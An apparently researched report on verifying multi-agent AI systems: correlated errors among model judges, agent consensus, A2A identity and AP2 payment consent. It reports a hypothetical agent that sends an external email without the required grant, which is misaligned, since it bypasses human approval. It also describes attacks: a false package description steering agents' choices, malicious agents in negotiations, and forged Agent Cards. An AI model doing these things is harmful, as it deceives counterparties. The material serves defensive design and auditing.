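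By this measure, the three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

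Kohli's figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each test question was whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with those people. The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### Is a vote better than the best model?

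People usually ask several models to get a better answer, but a vote often doesn't provide one. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right. Kohli's panel of nine beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

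Adding judges that make different errors can help, but the accuracy of the individual judges also matters. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six of the strongest, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had an effective number of only 1.41 but scored 93.3% on the same questions. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

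Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by reading judgements from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. A user choosing a second model to check the first would probably gain more from an accurate model than from one of a different family.

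They also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges two opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, they also share an error, but the check misses it.

Agreement is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer to any of 530 maths problems. They did agree on a wrong answer to six of 198 science questions, though only four of these were genuine shared errors. In one of the six, all four models gave energy per mole, but the answer key was in energy per gram. Similarly, two rebuilders are very unlikely to produce the same wrong package by accident, so a match is good evidence that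 they started from the same material.

Voting among models can't produce the right answer if none of them gives it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models studied got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 cases, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

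### Agreement among AI agents

Even if agents have independent information, they still have to settle on one answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could do this. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if, within 50 rounds, they all settled on a number that one of them had started with. It made no difference to them which number they chose.

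Groups of AI agents with no faulty members succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Agents using the larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, and those using the smaller model in 15.8%. Bigger groups did worse. Warning the larger model's agents that some members might be malicious reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although no malicious agents were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The groups succeeded even less often, mainly because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. For the pump company, this would mean late payments more often than wrong ones.

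These failures are consistent with the classical result. A group of 11 with three faulty members satisfies the 3*f* + 1 bound, but the bound guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and these agents were negotiating in text instead of following one. With no faulty agents, a short program would succeed every time by having everyone adopt the lowest number proposed. The malicious agents also had to send the same message to everyone, whereas the classical problem is unsolvable for three participants because a faulty one can send different messages to the other two. The study covers only two fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, it seems sensible to have the models supply the values and ordinary software run the agreement procedure.

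Software can also combine agents' answers badly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier design that favours answers from agents that report high confidence, because a faulty agent can claim to be confident. In its own design, the receiving agent assesses each answer instead. This stops a faulty agent from inflating its own score, but a receiver that runs the same model as the sender may accept the sender's mistake.

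### Count origins, not reports

The rule for using several sources is to count independent origins, not the number of reports. A reader can apply it in three steps:

1. Trace each report back to whoever first observed, measured or computed the fact.
2. Group together any reports that a single false entry, compromised account or shared mistake could make wrong at the same time.
3. Count the groups. Two can reveal a conflict but can't settle it. A single reader needs 2*f* + 1 groups to outvote *f* false ones, and several readers that must agree using unsigned messages need at least 3*f* + 1 independent participants.

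Suppose the payment program finds five confirmations that the pumps have arrived: the warehouse agent's status, a stock count based on that status, an accounting agent's summary of both, the carrier's tracking page, and an email from the supplier that quotes the tracking page. These come from only two sources, the dock scanners and the carrier's scan. If the two disagree, the program should hold the payment and ask someone to check.

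The number of origins also depends on the question. The dock scanners and the carrier are two origins for the claim that forty crates arrived. Neither observed the contents, so the company has five reports that the crates contain pumps but no origin for that claim until somebody opens a crate.

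## What records are needed between agents of different organisations?

If the pump company opens a crate and finds scrap metal, it will want its money back, but the supplier may reply that the crate held pumps when it left. The company can offer a photograph, a stock count and a log. Its own managers would probably accept these records, but the supplier has less reason to, because the company made all three and would gain €18,000 if the supplier believed them.

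### Three tiers of governance

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned a study of this problem from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example at the pump company |
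|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, for every agent | All the agents come from that organisation | Its own purchasing, warehouse and payment programs |
| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that they all join | The agreement and the shared infrastructure | The supplier's agent, working under a supply contract |
| Open | No central authority, at most voluntary standards | Whatever each side can verify, or none | An unknown seller's agent that answers a request for prices |

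It's easy to put a system in the wrong tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers or suppliers leaves the first tier once any of them starts using an agent. The pump company's system left that tier when the company gave the supplier's agent access to the order file.

In the first tier, the company can read every log and cancel any key. In the second, each organisation keeps its own logs, identity systems and monitoring, which don't work together unless somebody arranges it. An organisation can't reverse a completed deal alone. It has to ask the other organisation, use the contract or go to court, all of which take far longer than the agents took to make the deal.

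The supplier also benefits from an earlier recorded delivery time and the company from a later one, and either can write a false entry in its own log without breaking into any system. A signed statement is therefore most useful as evidence against whoever signed it. The supplier's signed receipt for €18,000 is good evidence that the company paid, but the company's own log of the transfer is weak evidence. Each side needs to hold statements signed by the other. In the Notarized Agents design, for example, the service that receives a call signs the receipt.

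Even a shared record written honestly can mislead if the two sides read it differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order for quantity 18, dated 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent plans 18 crates for 3 July. Signing the order would not prevent this, so the organisations have to agree beforehand on what each field means and whose reading counts in a dispute.

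### How Agent2Agent identifies an agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a set of message formats and rules for agents that give one another tasks. Google created it, and in August 2026 Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported its move to the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0 is its first stable specification, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

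Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that names its provider, lists its skills and gives the address for sending it tasks. Providers usually publish the card at a standard location on their website. The pump company's agent would identify the supplier's agent like this:

1. It fetches the card over an encrypted connection. The website's certificate links the connection to the supplier's web address.
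2. If the card has a signature, the agent puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't affect the hash. It then tests the signature with the supplier's public key.
3. It sends the task to the address on the card, with login credentials that it obtained separately. The supplier's server must authenticate every request and then decides, by its own rules, what the caller may do.

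Providers may leave their cards unsigned, and the specification recommends checking signatures but doesn't strictly require it. The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, makes the narrower claim that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. After checking the signature, whoever reads the card must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

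Ghumare's account is more accurate. A card can include the web address of the key that verifies it, so a forger could sign a fake card and point to their own key. The test is useful only if the company already knows which key or web address belongs to the supplier, and A2A has no standard registry where it could look this up.

A genuine card can also be wrong. The provider describes the agent's skills on the card, and the protocol doesn't test them. Readers may keep copies of a card, and the signature doesn't have to include a date, so an outdated card can pass the signature check until the provider withdraws the key.

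A2A leaves most questions of authority to each server, but it has a sensible rule for when an agent needs permission partway through a task. The agent marks the task as waiting for authorisation and explains what it needs. If the client is an agent working for somebody else, it can pass the request on to them. According to Ghumare, the waiting status doesn't authorise anything by itself, and an agent must not assume that a credential it receives for one interruption covers later messages.

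### How the Agent Payments Protocol records consent

A shop that receives an order from an agent also needs to know whether a person agreed to the purchase. Merchants, card issuers and payment networks don't routinely exchange this information, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents.

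*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), records consent in signed statements called mandates. It treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user has to approve the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that works without a language model. It also requires ordinary software, not a language model, to make every check.

Suppose a manager wants an agent to buy forty pumps by Friday for at most €18,000, and doesn't want to supervise it:

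1. The manager reads the limits on the trusted screen and signs two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money. Both name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent finds a seller, which signs the finished order of forty pumps for €17,600.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this order. Each is tied to a hash of the seller's signed order, so neither will work for a different one.
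4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the closed payment mandate with the manager's limits. If it fits, the provider releases a payment credential.
5. The seller checks the closed checkout mandate against its own order and the manager's limits on the goods. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
6. The seller and the processor return receipts, each with a hash of the mandate it answers.

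If the seller had asked for €18,500, the purchase would have failed at step 4. Open mandates are unnecessary when the manager is present, because the manager sees the finished order and approves it directly.

In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks, so mandates have to remain usable. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, expects people to retrieve them days or months later. Mandates are better evidence than the pump company's order file because both sides have signed, which makes it hard for the manager to deny the limits or the seller to deny the price. But AP2 leaves the rules for keeping, retrieving and using this evidence to others.

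The record of consent has some weak points. A reader can accept a signature based on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, in effect taking the provider's word that the user agreed. To stop an agent from approving several orders with the same permission, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. That rule relies on the agent to obey it, though AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. A seller can't see orders placed elsewhere, so the credential provider is better placed to notice if a permission is used twice.

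A false description can also lead the agent to make a purchase that is within the manager's limits. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this with software packages. The publisher of one package added a false sentence about a competing package to its own description. An undefended agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases, and in 69 of the 72 when it carried a valid signature. Thirteen other agents did so in 50.7% of decisions, with rates ranging from none to almost all. If this happened in a purchase under AP2, the signed record would still be consistent.

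The proposed remedy is to check whether the writer has authority over the subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not a competitor's, and a registry can check whose package is being described without knowing whether the description is true. When this check was used to decide which descriptions needed action, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It can't catch a publisher that lies about its own package.

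| Question | Signed Agent Card in A2A | Mandates and receipts in AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Answered, if the reader tests the signature | Answered |
| Provenance | Answered only if the reader knows which key is the right one | Answered, if the reader has good reason to trust the user's credential or the agent provider |
| Authority | Left to each server | Answered for the purchase and its limits, but not for one shopping agent delegating to another |
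| Truth | Open | Open, including whether the goods arrive |
| Freshness | Partly answered, since a key can expire or its owner can withdraw it | Partly answered, since a mandate can expire, but the user may have second thoughts sooner |

### One email, three records

AP2 specifies in advance who signs what. For most other agent actions, somebody has to work out afterwards which records would prove a claim. Zhao does this for the earlier hypothetical example of a firm whose agent sends emails.

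The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify a period, a policy version or any records. Zhao's method requires the firm and its auditor to settle four things before they look at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The narrower claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 followed version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, before the agent sends such an email, a signed-in person must approve a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

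Three programs write the records. The agent logs its own actions, and an authorisation server logs the grants. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass, logs deliveries and computes each attachment's hash itself. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*, if the records establish that even one email broke the policy. When the breach is a missing grant, the log of grants has to be complete for the relevant period.
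- *Supported*, if the records cover every email in the period and show that each one followed the policy.
- *Undecidable* in all other cases. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding for this email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Sent at 10:02:14 under a named grant | A person approved that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | Followed the policy |
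| tx-23 | Sent after a confirmation in the chat window, with no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Sent, with no grant named | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account, which others share | Undecidable |

The only approval for tx-23 is in the agent's own log. Somebody may have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the entry can't establish that a person approved, because the agent writes that log. P-7 requires a grant in any case. This one email makes the verdict on the whole March claim "contradicted", however many good emails the auditor finds afterwards.

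Without tx-23, the verdict would be "undecidable", because the claim is supported only if every delivery in the gateway's March log has a matching grant, and the auditor has matched only tx-19.

Emails tx-23 and tx-31 both lack a grant, but only one still has the log that would prove the breach. A firm that expects an unfavourable verdict therefore has an incentive to lose the log. Zhao reports a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. Two companies could settle this in their contract, for example by agreeing that a side loses the dispute if it fails to produce a log it promised to keep.

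In the example, one firm owns all three programs, but different teams run them. Zhao's proofs assume that the team running the agent can't alter the other two records. An outside customer might reasonably doubt this and also ask for a record from the recipient's mail server. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under an amendment of July 2026, this applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A program that pays for pumps is probably in neither group. Zhao points out that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

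Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. At the end of September 2026, an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft called AI Identity Management System, dated September 2026. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", which is the problem with tx-23. These requirements apply only to software that implements the draft and create no legal duty. The seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent sent an email, without recording to whom.

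NIST had two relevant initial public drafts in September. AI 300-1, from July, covers public documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place to describe an approval step. AI 200-2, from August, is about evaluating AI systems.

Zhao's main proposal for future guidance is that a named second party keep its own record of each kind of consequential action, and that the two records be compared regularly. For the pump company's payments, the bank could be that party.

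### Privacy, cost and small participants

Records that another company can check also reveal information to that company. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, objects that Agent Cards expose all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks. Because the card is the same everywhere, observers can also link the agent's dealings in different places.

The proposal addresses this with selective disclosure. The signer hashes each field separately, with some random data added, and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then reveal a few fields, and the reader can check those against the list without seeing the others. AP2 requires agents to reveal only the limits a reader needs for its check. In the pump example, the credential provider needs to see the €18,000 ceiling, but the seller does not. Hiding it from the seller helps the company the next time it negotiates.

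AP2 also ties the payment to the order through a hash, so the payment companies don't need the order itself. Someone could still try to work out the order's contents by hashing likely orders until one matched. To prevent this, AP2 requires the seller to use a type of signature that differs each time, and includes that signature in the hash. For logs, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can read them and for how long.

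The objection about cost is more about upkeep than computing, because adapting to a protocol change can take months. Version 1.0 of A2A broke the programs that read the previous version's messages, and according to Ghumare, the official JavaScript toolkit wasn't ready until four months after the specification was final.

Approval also takes people's time, and someone who has to approve every action separately may start approving without thinking. Zhao replies that one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person reads the batch once and the auditor can still check it.

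Small firms may find all this hard to set up. AP2 lets a small shop delegate the checks to its payment processor, though the shop then depends more on that processor. Lists of trusted agent providers are a harder problem, because whoever maintains a list can shut out a small developer whose signatures are valid. AP2's alternative is the user's own credential, which works only if sellers accept it. Similarly, anyone can publish an Agent Card on their own website, but buyers may look only in catalogues whose owners choose the entries. It is too early to tell how many small firms this will exclude.

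The pump company and its supplier could do without most of these mechanisms because they know each other and already have a contract. They could add a page to the contract that defines "delivered", names who may sign for a delivery, and lists the records each side must keep and for how long. The supplier would sign each order it accepts, the company would sign for the pumps after someone has opened the crates, and each would keep the other's signature.
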